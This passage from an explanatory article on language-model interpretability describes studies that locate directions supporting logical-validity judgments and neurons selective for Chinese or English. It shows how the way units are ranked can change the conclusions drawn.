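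The similarity measures cover the prompts but not the answers. For instance, many arithmetic and code tasks end in a number, so neurons that help produce numbers would appear in all of them.

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, controlled for the form of the answer by having models judge whether a short argument was valid and answer "1" or "2". The 10,720 arguments included equal numbers of valid and invalid ones, with and without a negated conclusion in the rule, so the models could not find the answer by counting those negations. The researchers searched one layer for the smallest set of directions (fixed combinations of units) that could support the task by itself, rather than ranking units. They replaced everything outside those directions with average values and checked whether the model still answered correctly.

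Two directions were enough in Qwen3-8B, and one was enough in Gemma-4-12B. Accuracy survived when nonwords replaced the ordinary words in the arguments. Removing these directions reduced accuracy on logic to about chance, but largely spared memory tasks, multiplication and general-knowledge questions. Some of those questions also had "1" and "2" as their answers, so the directions can't simply be how the model writes either digit. But they may carry only the verdict on whether an argument is valid. The selected layers are close to where a linear classifier can first read validity from the activations, so the earlier layers, which all run normally, could already have done the inference using many more directions.

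### When the ranking method changes the answer

Better inputs aren't enough if the conclusion depends on how the researcher ranks the units. Wu and colleagues tested this with Chinese and English. They located neurons selective for each language, disabled them, and measured how much worse the model predicted 44 new sentences in each language. Their main ranking multiplied each neuron's activation by how sensitive the prediction error was to that neuron. With this ranking, disabling the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but disabling the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only 5.

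They then ranked the neurons in nine models by the difference in activation between the two languages, which is closer to what a localiser does. With this ranking, each language showed a significant effect in seven of the nine models. A researcher using the first ranking would conclude that models have specialised neurons for Chinese but usually not for English, but the second ranking shows no such asymmetry. Wu and colleagues conclude only that most models contain some neurons specific to a language. The sentences were translations of one another, which balances their meaning but not necessarily their token counts or surprisal, so matching them on these might change the result again.

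Jamaa and colleagues found weak specificity, while Han and colleagues found strong specificity. This difference may partly reflect how each study ranked units. To isolate the effect of better controls, a researcher can compare the old and new controls under both ranking methods. If the located set changes in the same way under both, the ranking method is unlikely to be the cause of the change.
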